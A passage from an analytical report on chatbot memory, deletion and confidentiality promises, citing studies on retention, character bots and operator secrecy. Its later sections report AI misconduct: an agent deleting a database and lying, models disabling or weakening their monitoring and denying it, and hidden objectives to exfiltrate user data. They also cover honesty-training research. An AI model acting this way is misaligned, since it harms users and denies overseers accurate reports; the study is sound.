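So misplaced trust can explain only part of what patients disclose. The mental health interviews suggest other reasons. Ten of the 21 participants described professional help as too expensive or otherwise out of reach, and warning them that a chatbot is not confidential would not change that. Eleven took no precautions. Seven of these acknowledged that disclosure might harm them but put immediate relief first, and five of the eleven thought precautions were pointless because companies would get the data anyway.

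### Confiding in something that is not a person

Some people confide in a chatbot because no person seems to be there. One of the 21 interviewees felt safer telling ChatGPT about traumatic experiences because it "isn't an actual person" and would not judge her. Another trusted a chatbot more than therapists because he suspected them of prolonging treatment for the fees. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 36% of people who used AI for health information said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately.

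"Privately" here can only mean out of sight of a doctor or a relative. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, distinguishes horizontal privacy, which concerns what a user reveals to the companion, from vertical privacy, which concerns what the company can learn. The woman who felt safer with ChatGPT was right that it would not be shocked at her, but that did not tell her whether OpenAI's reviewers could read her chats. The study also cites earlier research in which avatars and a friendly manner increased users' trust and sense of privacy, although neither changes what a company stores.

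That research points to a second explanation, that people confide in chatbots because the software resembles a person. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, cite experiments in which participants disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. But in 2025 they interviewed 21 American users who had all at some point felt that a chatbot showed empathy, and most did not believe that it could share their feelings or care about them. They still told it highly sensitive things, because its answers fit the details of their situation and gave useful advice.

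A person can therefore know that a chatbot is a program and still tell it too much. It is harder to tell from interviews how much more people disclose because no human is listening, since interviews record the reasons people give. To measure this, researchers would need to tell some participants that a person was reading and others that nobody was, then compare what each group disclosed.

### Children

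Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, studied children's beliefs about smart speakers. In autumn 2022, 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish primary schools filled in a questionnaire. The researchers also interviewed 28 children, the youngest aged six, in small groups.

Most children were cautious. About 82% said they told the speaker no secrets, and 62% trusted it less than a friend. Among the youngest, however, 49% trusted it as much as a friend and 13% trusted it more. Children aged 8 and 9 were also more likely than older children to tell it secrets.

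One girl who did confide in Alexa explained, "Friends have mouths – Alexa does not." Others feared that a secret would pass from one Alexa to the next until another child asked to hear it. Both ideas concern whether the speaker itself would repeat a secret, but the risk lies with the companies that receive the data, including outside firms whose add-on programs can request personal details. None of the children interviewed showed any awareness that such firms might already hold data about their families. A few of those who filled in the questionnaire came closer to recognizing the risk, and one wrote that Alexa listens and tells "the company that it works for".

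On the questionnaire, 71% of the children said they would be upset if strangers could hear everything they said to the speaker, compared with 34% if people at home could. In the interviews, however, most also disliked the idea of their family listening, especially brothers and sisters, because they expected to be embarrassed. Most said they would use the speaker much less, or only for practical things such as switching on lights, if relatives or strangers could listen. Although these are predictions by children under 12 about a speaker, rather than evidence of what teenagers have done with a chatbot, they lend some support to the worry that parental alerts could stop the people they are meant to protect from speaking openly.

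One group of older boys saw no point in telling Alexa a secret. One of them said that parents would probably do something about the problem, whereas Alexa would only offer adverts, so he saw an adult finding out as a reason to share it.

*Robot-Mediated Interviews* cites a higher figure from a study by Fior and colleagues, now more than a decade old, in which 46% of children said they would share a secret with a robot. The two results are not directly comparable, since one concerns what children say they would do with a robot and the other what they say they do with a speaker. Neither is much of a guide to today's assistants. A smart speaker in 2022 answered brief commands, while a chatbot can hold a sympathetic conversation for an hour and, on a linked ChatGPT account, trigger a warning to a parent.

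The 14-year-old who has stopped taking tablets is also older than any child in the Scottish study. Andries and Robertson cite earlier research suggesting that children may not fully grasp how complex the internet is until 13 or later. A teenager may well understand that a chat goes to a company's computers but be unable to work out whether that company will tell a parent. Adults who have tested the alerts could not predict them either.

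### The cost of being wrong

A patient who believes that HIPAA covers every conversation about health may paste a whole hospital letter, with name and date of birth, into an ordinary consumer app. A patient who believes that an employer will see everything may ask about side effects without mentioning that they stopped taking their tablets three weeks ago. The assistant will then answer as if they were still taking the tablets. A few of Malki and colleagues' participants noticed a milder form of this problem when they stripped personal details from their questions and got answers that were too general to use.

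Withholding or disguising details can also make it easier for users to ask. Ten of the 21 people in the mental health interviews did this, and they said it made them far more comfortable discussing their feelings. One woman of retirement age asked the chatbot to treat her troubles as those of a character in a book. But this works best when users know which details identify them and which ones the answer depends on. A frightened 14-year-old may name their school but omit the name of the medicine, which the chatbot needs to answer the question.

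Users who trust a chatbot too much may be harmed years later, if their chats are leaked or sold. Harm from too much distrust is hard to detect, because nobody records the questions that a patient or a child decides not to ask. Surveys of chatbot users probably understate this harm. Malki, Gumusel, Tran and their colleagues all recruited people who already used chatbots, so they missed anyone whose fears had kept them away entirely.

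## Can an assistant report accurately what it remembers?

Users can ask an assistant what it has kept about them, and it will usually give a fluent and confident answer. But the model that writes the answer is separate from the software that stores the user's details, and receives only what that software retrieves for the question.

### How a wrong answer comes about

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) suggests asking where a product stores information and how it reuses it, rather than whether the model "remembers me". The information may be in the model's weights (the numbers fixed during training), in the current input, or in logs and profiles outside the model.

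Suppose the patient asks the clinic's assistant, "What do you remember about me?" In a typical design, software searches the stored notes and old chats for items that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The model receives the note about the tablets only if the search selects it. The patient's question names no topic, so the search has little to match. It is more likely to find the note if the patient asks, "Do you remember which medicines I take?", because that wording resembles the note. This probably explains the results below, but it is not established, because the major providers do not explain their selection methods in detail.

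The input also contains no list of what the search left out. If a model receives three notes, its input doesn't show whether the store holds three or three hundred, and the model cannot see logs or backups. It still replies, because providers train it to answer questions. It might present the three notes as everything the assistant has stored, or give a stock sentence about not keeping personal data. Either reply misinforms the user, though the model isn't hiding anything, since it never received the missing facts.

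Researchers disagree about whether models can report even on their own internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence as mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than another model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some access to its own internal states. In other work, models asked to explain an answer generally gave a plausible justification and left out the bias that had influenced them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In the first, simple classifiers given only the input could match the models. In the second, the models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to the input.

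This dispute matters less for reports of what is in memory, because even a model with perfect insight into its own workings could not report a note that the software had not retrieved. It matters more when a user asks why the assistant brought something up, because the explanation may be a guess.

The input can also contain details that the user never typed. Surfshark's *Data retention and AI chatbots* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers gave five chatbots scripted personal details, then asked each one to summarize everything it knew. Gemini gave the researchers' real location in one of six conversations and Meta AI in three, although the scripts contained no clue to it. Surfshark attributes this to the IP address, which roughly locates an internet connection. Surfshark sells privacy products, so it benefits when people worry about privacy. The trial was also a limited test of recall,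 because the researchers asked for the summary right after each script, when the details were still in the conversation.

### What five assistants disclosed about two invented people

In *FORGETMENOT*, published in November 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou tested memory across separate conversations in ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They invented two people and gave each about 83 attributes in 11 categories, from a phone number and a favourite food to a medical condition, a divorce and a history of self-harm. In June and July 2026 they ran about 3,800 sessions on free accounts through the chatbots' ordinary websites. They used about 640 of these to supply the details and the rest to ask about them.

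In the first set of accounts, the invented user disclosed the details in passing while asking for help with everyday tasks such as writing an e-mail, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chats but left the saved memory in place. To look for the details, they read the memory panel, the settings page where some services list their notes. They also asked the assistant both general questions, such as "What do you remember about me?", and questions about each attribute by name. Software based on GPT-4.1 compared the replies with the true values, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 99% of a sample of 500.

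| Assistant | Memory panel | General question | Specific questions | Found by any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| Copilot | none | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemini | none | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The percentages are shares of the attributes. Those for specific questions, and Replika's total, follow from gaps and averages that Jarin and colleagues report.

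No single method of checking what an assistant remembered was best for every assistant. ChatGPT's memory panel showed about half of what the researchers eventually found, and its answer to the general question revealed even less. Claude stored the least and gave the least complete answer to the general question, covering 6% of attributes, but its panel was far more informative. The Gemini and Copilot panels showed nothing from these chats, so the general question was the better source for those assistants, even though it missed about half of the total.

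An attribute counts as found if it surfaced at least once, so the totals overstate how much a typical exchange reveals. Only 35% of ChatGPT's individual answers to specific questions contained the true value, compared with about 25% for Copilot and about 10% for Gemini and Claude.

At these lower rates, the assistants reveal less, but their denials are also less reliable. If the researchers asked about every attribute equally often, a detail that ChatGPT gave at least once came up in about half of its answers to that question (35.0 divided by 71.1). The same calculation gives about 34% for Gemini, so a user who asked once about such a detail would fail to get it about two times in three, even though Gemini could produce it on another attempt. Part of this variation may reflect differences between the two invented people rather than between repeated answers.

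In one exchange, Copilot said it did not have the user's date of birth, then gave the date when prompted in a different way. Jarin and colleagues used several indirect prompts that either pressured the assistant or gave it a task that required the missing detail. Some attributes, including details about self-harm, emerged only in response to these prompts.

An assistant may be right not to disclose something it remembers. Providers train assistants to be careful with identity numbers and other sensitive data, and someone else might be using the account. Gemini cited a privacy or safety policy in 27.5% of its replies to the indirect prompts, compared with 2.5% for Replika. Such a refusal protects the user without misleading them. But "I don't have that information" is false if the service has stored it, and a lay user cannot tell a false denial from a true one.

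### Memory or guesswork?

An assistant might correctly guess a user's nationality or marital status without having stored it, because many people share the same one. To reduce this risk, Jarin and colleagues chose rare but plausible values, checked that an older language model assigned them low probability, and generated identity numbers at random. These methods work well for a passport number or an unusual illness, but much less well for attributes with only a few possible values, such as gender or whether someone drinks alcohol. The researchers do not describe a control account, in which the assistant would be asked the same questions without first being told anything.

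The deletion test, described below, partly fills this gap. After the researchers deleted everything, Gemini's rate of correct answers to specific questions fell from 10.3% to zero and Claude's from 10.1% to 0.6%. If the two assistants had been guessing, their rates should have stayed about the same. The argument does not work for ChatGPT, which still answered 26.7% correctly. But after deletion ChatGPT disclosed details that seem very hard to guess, including ulcerative colitis and the approval of an American H-1B work visa.

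Two invented people are enough to show that the gap exists, since one detail that an assistant can produce but the panel omits would prove it, but they are too few to estimate its size. The 83 attributes of one person are not independent tests, because a service may keep or drop several together when it summarises a chat. The invented lives were also unusually eventful. A real patient who mentions one illness in a year of chats about recipes and spreadsheets might leave a smaller trace, or one that stands out more.

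The percentages describe five free services in the summer of 2026. Free accounts are a reasonable place to start, because a 14-year-old is likely to have one, but paid versions may store more, and a clinic's assistant may run under quite different settings. The products also change quickly. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their long-term memory during the study, so Jarin and colleagues had to exclude them.

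The five companies do not appear to have responded publicly to the findings, and the researchers do not mention notifying them. Without an explanation from the companies, outsiders cannot tell where the undisplayed details were stored. Jarin and colleagues describe them as internal memory that users cannot see, but they could also be extracts from chats that the deletion had not yet reached. An incomplete summary is at least consistent with OpenAI's own account, since the company warns of omissions on its help page.

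### Pasted text and sent e-mails

In another set of accounts, the invented user pasted in text, such as an e-mail or a personal note, that contained phrases like "remember this", and asked the assistant to rewrite or summarise it. The assistants often treated the phrase as an instruction, though a person reading the request would understand that it belonged to the pasted text. The share of attributes found rose from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot, from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude and from 33.7% to 44.6% for Gemini. It rose only slightly for ChatGPT and fell for Replika. Claude had kept no identifiers from the ordinary chats, but it kept half of those in the pasted text, including legal names and phone numbers.

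The researchers also recorded how often each assistant acknowledged saving a detail. Gemini did so in 82.3% of attempts, but only 44.6% of the attributes surfaced later. Claude did so in 21.2%, and 47.0% surfaced. The comparison is loose because one figure counts attempts and the other counts attributes. The researchers also deleted the chats before checking, which can only reduce what surfaces, so Gemini's acknowledgements may have been true when it made them. Claude's figures are harder to explain by deletion, and they suggest that a user who receives no confirmation cannot conclude that the assistant has saved nothing.

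Jarin and colleagues used Gemini to test whether stored details could reach an outsider, because only Gemini would send an e-mail without further help. They counted a leak when a detail appeared in the e-mail the recipient received but not in the conversation preceding it. Leaks occurred in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 attributes (71%) leaked at least once. The leaked details included a home address, an emergency procedure after a miscarriage, and heavy drinking with blackouts. Identifiers such as passport numbers mostly did not leak.

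The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke leaks, so 31.9% is not an estimate of how often Gemini discloses secrets when someone asks it to write to a landlord. The test does show that stored details can leave the service even if the user does not mention them that day. A user who had asked Gemini beforehand what it remembered would have got an incomplete list of the details at risk.

### After the user presses delete

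Jarin and colleagues next deleted both the chats and the saved memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. For specific questions, the table gives the share of answers that contained the true value. "Before" means that the researchers had deleted only the chats.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, before | Ordinary chats, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
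| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

Deletion worked well for Claude and fairly well for Gemini, although the researchers' Gemini accounts lacked the "delete all" option described in Google's instructions. For ChatGPT, deletion removed less than half of the information that specific questions could retrieve.

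Deleting chats from Copilot made almost no difference to the accounts with ordinary chats but removed nearly everything from the accounts with pasted text. If Copilot had ignored deletion, the results for both sets should have stayed high. The command may have failed in some accounts, or it may have taken longer than 48 hours to take effect, in which case a later test might have found less. Providers do warn of delays. But a user who checks two days after deleting a chat can't tell, any more than the researchers could, whether to wait longer or try again.

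One of five people Surfshark interviewed had used ChatGPT as a substitute for a therapist he could no longer afford. He thought deleting his chat history would erase those conversations, and was surprised when the chatbot could still recall details about him. He may have deleted the chats but not the notes ChatGPT had saved about him.

Asking an assistant to forget is less reliable than using the delete button. Surfshark held six scripted conversations with each of five chatbots and ended every one by asking, "Can you forget everything you know about me?" Meta AI pointed to its privacy page in five of its six replies. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity were much less consistent. The same chatbot might say in one conversation that the company could delete the user's data and in another that it stored no personal information. Surfshark checked the privacy policies and found that the companies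 typically do collect conversation logs and account details. Surfshark's commercial interest might bias its commentary, but anyone can repeat the question and compare the replies.

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, tested what happens after an assistant agrees to forget something. In August 2026 she told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget it, and the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Copilot removed a sensitive fact from its saved memories and replied that it would not retain it, then referred to it later in the chat. The facts reappeared because they were still in the conversation and the models could not remove them. These are single examples, so they don't establish a failure rate. Ohrimenko informed the companies, which acknowledged her reports.

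Gemini lets users delete individual messages, so Ohrimenko tried a more careful deletion. She told Gemini that she lived in Paris, asked about swimming and museums, then deleted every message that named the city. A reply about the Seine and a list of Paris museums remained. When she asked for help with a job application, Gemini gave Paris as her preferred location. A patient who deletes the sentence about the tablets could leave behind a reply that discusses withdrawal symptoms.

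### Notes nobody asked for

Users can rarely check an assistant's report against their own recollection of what they asked it to save, because they asked for almost none of what it saved. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mainly in Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to obtain their data and donated it for research. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 notes on 65 of them. The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save", and found an explicit request behind only 84 notes, or 4%. ChatGPT had written the rest without being asked.

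About 28% of the notes contained personal data as European law defines it, such as a name or details of someone's finances. About 7% contained data in specially protected categories, most often health, and 35% of the participants had a note about their health. OpenAI said on its help page at the time that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details proactively. The figures for personal and health data are approximate, because a model classified the notes and its labels matched the researchers' only 74% of the time on a sample of 100. The model also found that 52% of notes recorded a mental state, usually a wish or a goal, and this figure is more reliable because the labels matched 93% of the time.

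Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a larger but rougher analysis, found even fewer requests. He used GPT-5 to label 12,112 notes from 766 users and found signs of an explicit request behind 0.6% of them. He calls the work a first pass, done in a few hours. About 65% of the notes were mundane, such as a preference for short answers, but 23 amounted to medical records. One of these listed six drugs, most with doses.

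More than a quarter of the users had notes that identified other people, including children, former partners and colleagues. If a parent asks ChatGPT what to do about a 14-year-old who has stopped taking tablets, the resulting note is stored in the parent's account. The teenager cannot see or delete it, or find out about it by asking ChatGPT from their own account.

The notes can also be wrong, so an assistant can report them faithfully and still misinform the user. Dash and colleagues had a model compare each note with the user's messages. It rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and the note recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Some ratings were too low because the model could not see files that users had uploaded.

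That error is harmless, but the same process can turn a passing mood into a lasting trait. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models that wrote memory notes after everyday chats, some of which contained one passing remark about anxiety over numbers or forms. When the remark was present, the notes mentioned such anxiety 78% of the time for one model and at least 99% for the other four, compared with 5% or less when it was absent. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found a more serious error in two openly available assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When they stored a suggestion that the user had never accepted, they recorded it as a confirmed fact 86–100% of the time. If a clinic's assistant did this, its own suggestion that a patient halve a dose could become a note that the patient takes half.

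### Could an assistant give a true account?

Developers could make these reports more accurate by tying the model's statements to events in the storage software. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that announces it has saved something only after the software confirms that it has written the record. The system saves a statement to the user's profile only if it classifies the statement as a lasting fact about the user or a request to remember. For example, it would save "keep forty as my usual limit" to the profile but keep "only sixty dollars tonight" with the evening's task. Waiting for confirmation would prevent false claims of saving, and the profile rule should reduce the number of notes that surprise the user.

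Forgetting requires a record of where each message came from. Ohrimenko's definition of deletion covers the original message, every reply the model wrote with that message in its input, every reply written from those replies, and so on. Under this rule, deleting "I live in Paris" also deletes a reply about the Seine. If the model received the whole conversation every time, deleting the first message would delete every later reply. Her system, DeLLM, therefore gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages and records which ones it used.

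She tested DeLLM with facts about fictional people, scoring how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's reply. With the small model GPT-5 nano and ordinary memory, a deletion request lowered the score for the deleted facts only from 83.2 to 77.5. With DeLLM, that score fell from 91.3 to 15.8, close to the 10.3 the model scored with no memory, and the score for the other facts barely changed. Deletion was less complete with GPT-4.1 nano, which still scored 20.4 afterward, compared with 1.5 with no memory.

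Both designs cover only the memory the assistant uses to reply. Ohrimenko's definition does not require the service to physically erase a message, as long as the model can no longer receive it. An assistant built this way could correctly tell the patient that it no longer has the sentence about the tablets while the provider still holds a copy in its logs.

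## Can an assistant be believed when it says it will not tell anyone?

An assistant that says "I won't tell anyone" can be wrong for four reasons. The model may not know what the surrounding system does with the chat. It may be playing a character who would promise secrecy. The provider or operator may have told it to hide something, or it may hide something without being told to. The user could see the same promise in every case, but the remedies differ. For example, training a model to be more honest cannot give it missing facts about the service.

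### What the model does not know

A model has no access to its provider's logs, and it may also have very little information about the product it is part of. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, a model inside another company's app cannot determine whether anyone besides that company is using it, or how its input and output relate to what a user sees. If the clinic's software copied every message to a nurse, the model's input might not show this.

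An operator can also send the model a conversation containing replies that the model never wrote. A promise of secrecy written by the clinic's web designer could therefore appear as the assistant's own, and the model will probably stick to it. The clinic may not know all of the model's instructions either, because OpenAI can add some that operators do not see.

An honest assistant would say it does not know who can read the chat and would point the patient to the clinic's privacy notice. This requires no new technology. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec defined honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An assistant that says "nobody will see this" fails that standard even if nobody does see it, because it had no grounds for the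 claim.

### Characters who promise secrecy

Users of Character.AI, the app whose bankruptcy put its users' chats up for sale, can create their own characters. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters for the American consumer groups U.S. PIRG Education Fund and Consumer Federation of America. They held an open-ended conversation about mental health with each character and asked, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?"

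All five promised confidentiality. One replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." Another gave the assurance about "the okay" that the US Trustee later quoted in the bankruptcy case. At the time, Character.AI's terms gave the company the right to distribute and commercialize whatever users typed, and the company did not appear to let users opt out of having their chats used for training.

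The psychiatrist character allowed two exceptions to confidentiality, for the user's consent and for a risk of harm to the user or others. A human psychiatrist would mention the same exceptions. The reply also included a stage direction in which the psychiatrist puts aside an imaginary notebook. The model seems to have written what a psychiatrist in a story would say, without reference to how Character.AI handles data.

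The Consumer Federation of America had raised the problem seven months earlier. *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), from the federation and more than 20 other groups, asked state attorneys general, licensing boards and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, a similar service. A therapist character on Character.AI had told testers that everything was confidential unless a court demanded it. A character on Meta's service claimed that their conversation was "Protected by law (HIPAA compliant)" and never shared with anyone. Some patients already believe, mistakenly, that HIPAA covers their chats, and such a reply would reinforce that belief.

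A chatbot character can claim a licence and promise confidentiality without its creator asking for either. Testers at the Consumer Federation of America built a "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. It still claimed a licence in North Carolina and gave a number that was not in the state's register of social workers. The model has presumably learned from human writing that therapists have licences and keep secrets, so it makes both claims. The failure is avoidable, since ChatGPT made no such claims about licences or confidentiality when the federation tested it.

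Both documents come from campaigners who wanted regulators to act. The five conversations show that some very popular characters have made false promises, but they are too few to establish how often this happens. According to the complaint, the most popular therapist character on Character.AI had 46 million interactions.

A user who accepts that a Character.AI therapist is invented might still take its promise of confidentiality as information about the app, because the user is asking what will happen to a real secret. Character.AI could answer that it displays a warning that everything being said is fiction, which, read literally, includes the promise. Hengesbach and Winters describe the combination of the warning and the promises as confusing at best.

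A false promise of secrecy can do more harm when it comes with bad advice. Two of the five characters eventually supported the test user in coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision, and one wrote, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." A patient who has stopped taking their tablets might tell such a character instead of their doctor.

### What an operator may tell the model to hide

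A clinic might have good reasons to keep its system prompt private, and a school might not want pupils to read the instructions that stop its tutor from giving away answers. But the same secrecy can hide an instruction to pass on what users say.

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, then its other instructions, then the operator's (OpenAI calls operators "developers"), and then the user's. OpenAI gives operators wide latitude because it trusts that "those who impose overly restrictive rules on end users will be less competitive". This argument is weak for confidentiality because users cannot leave an operator over an instruction they never see, and patients rarely choose a clinic for its chatbot.

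OpenAI promises people transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, but only in its own consumer products. It encourages operators to do the same but does not require it. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model should refuse to reveal privileged instructions, but it should not deny that they exist or invent another reason for its behaviour.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, reorganised around five values, on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI now emphasises the exposure of private personal information more when it explains what its highest-ranking rules are for.

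Under new guidance on context, the model should not give away private information, and it should work remembered details into its replies silently or naturally where possible. The second instruction probably makes conversation smoother, but it removes one of the few ways a user might notice that the service has kept something.

Another new section requires the model to support human oversight, make its actions easy to understand and flag signs that it is pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This openness is for the people who supervise the model. It does not require the model to report users or entitle users to know what the supervisors see.

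Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but the two companies treat secret instructions in much the same way. An operator can give Claude a different name and personality, limit the topics it discusses and keep the system prompt confidential. Claude may decline to repeat the prompt, but should not claim it has none. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot explain why. It also should not help an operator collect users' data illegally.

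The constitution also rules out deliberately misleading people with technically true statements. "I won't tell anyone" can be one if the assistant sends nothing itself but knows that the clinic's staff will read the chat.

Suppose the clinic's system prompt tells the assistant to alert a nurse when a patient stops a medicine, and to keep its instructions confidential. Both companies' rules would allow the assistant to answer, "I can't discuss my instructions," but not, "No, this stays between us." A patient who receives the second answer cannot tell whether the model is following the rules or breaking them. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 text that "our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec."

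### Training a model to reveal hidden instructions

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make a model admit what its instructions told it to hide. They started with 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects, each with a right and a wrong answer, and built 770 short conversations from them. The assistant answers correctly in half of the conversations and wrongly in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly.

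The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these conversations, a step called self-report fine-tuning. The model learned to make occasional mistakes and to admit them. Nothing in the training material mentioned secret instructions.

They then gave the model four much longer tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns. In each, the system prompt contained a hidden objective alongside the ordinary one, with an instruction to keep the hidden one strictly confidential. For example, while organising a day trip, the model had to keep sending the user's location to an outside e-mail address. In another, it worked as a tutor and tried to get the user's e-mail address. The researchers ran each task 20 times with the hidden objective and 20 times without it.

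Afterwards they questioned the model, starting with a multiple-choice question about whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1. If a model had a hidden objective in 100 runs and none in another 100, it might admit the objective in 97 of the first group and falsely confess in one of the second. Precision would then be 97/98, recall would be 97/100, and F1 would be about 0.98. The model averaged this score after training. Before training, it scored 0 because it never admitted a hidden objective.

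The untrained model scored 0 even though some of its answers were true, since it also said "no" when it had nothing to hide. Its denials were useless as evidence because it would have given them either way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 assistants have secret instructions to report their users. If all 1,000 deny it, 10% of the denials are false, and a user who asks learns nothing. With the rates in the example above, only 3 of the 100 would deny it, along with 891 of the other 900. About 0.3% of denials would then be false, so a "no" would give the user some evidence that the assistant has no such instructions.

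The trained model also revealed what the objective was, though less reliably. Questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the untrained model. In a harder version, the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it let slip that it had a second objective. The cover story made no difference in three of the four tasks.

### Why did it work, and at what cost?

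The wrong answers mattered, because when Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, without training it to make the mistakes itself, it revealed no details in any task. They also tested very hard questions that the model consistently and confidently got wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared when the training rewarded the model for admitting errors it did not believe it had made, but much of it returned when the admissions matched its mistaken beliefs. This suggests that the model learned to report what it believed, which need not be true. A model that wrongly believes nobody reads the chat would tell the user that nobody does.

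Training changed what the model admitted, but the model still pursued the hidden objectives about as successfully as before, so it still sent the user's location to the outside address. A model that breaks a user's confidence may admit it after the harm is done.

The training also made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow a system instruction that conflicted with a user's, from 72% of the time before training to 61% afterwards. Some of the new candour may therefore be ordinary disobedience, although the researchers doubt this is the main cause. Operators with legitimate secrets would have reason to avoid such a model. As an alternative, the researchers left the working model unchanged and had a trained copy answer questions about its transcripts. The copy detected somewhat less, and cover stories now reduced what it revealed.

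All the hidden objectives were in the system prompt. Li and colleagues warn that their results might not extend to aims acquired during training, which a model might not be able to describe. They cite some encouraging evidence from introspection research, in which models trained to write insecure code could describe their code as insecure. But Singh and colleagues re-examined similar experiments and found that a model's accurate statement about itself does not show that it introspected.

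The starting score of 0 is for GPT-4.1 and doesn't apply to assistants in general. Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, disclosed up to 40% of the hidden details without any special training.

### Concealment that nobody ordered

Models have also given false accounts of their conduct without being told to. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that reportedly deleted a live company database and then lied about it. They also cite tests in which OpenAI's o1, after taking a harmful action such as disabling oversight, usually denied it when questioned.

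*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two incidents in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The company could discover that the denial was false, whereas a patient who gets a false denial from a clinic's assistant has only the conversation as evidence.

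OpenAI had already tried a method meant for such cases, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After the model answers the user, a system message prompts it to write a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

The method depends on rewarding the main answer and the confession separately. Training rewards the answer for being correct, helpful, safe and so on, and a model can learn to score well by taking shortcuts. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a shortcut raises the confession's score without affecting the answer's, so the model gains nothing by hiding it.

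In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required word count after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, not just those that broke instructions, so it does not mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its violations. If the model had broken its instructions in a fifth of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. The 4.4% figure is still low for tasks chosen to cause trouble.

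In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit it, and its main answers got worse while appearing to get better. Its confessions still became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI suggests that an honest, well-supported account is easier to produce than a coherent false one, though this may be less true of a model skilled enough to write a convincing false account. OpenAI presents the work as a small proof of concept and adds that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

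OpenAI also found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as a model not realising it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate deceit but less so for someone asking about confidentiality, since one of the most likely causes of a false promise is that the model doesn't know how the surrounding system works.

### Would honesty training help with "Will you tell anyone?"

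No model in either experiment was asked whether it would keep a user's secret. The results would carry over only if the model had the relevant facts in its input. Li's model could disclose that it was sharing a location because the instruction to share it was in its system prompt. ChatGPT's alerts to parents depend on detection software and human reviewers, so a model could be honest about its own instructions and still lack the information to say whether a parent will hear about the tablets. Providers would have to put an accurate, current description of these arrangements into the system prompt.

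A confession also measures only whether the model followed its instructions. If a school tells its assistant to report certain messages and keep quiet about it, an assistant that does both has complied, and its confession could truthfully record no violation. The pupil would need a different kind of honesty, which training would have to reward separately.

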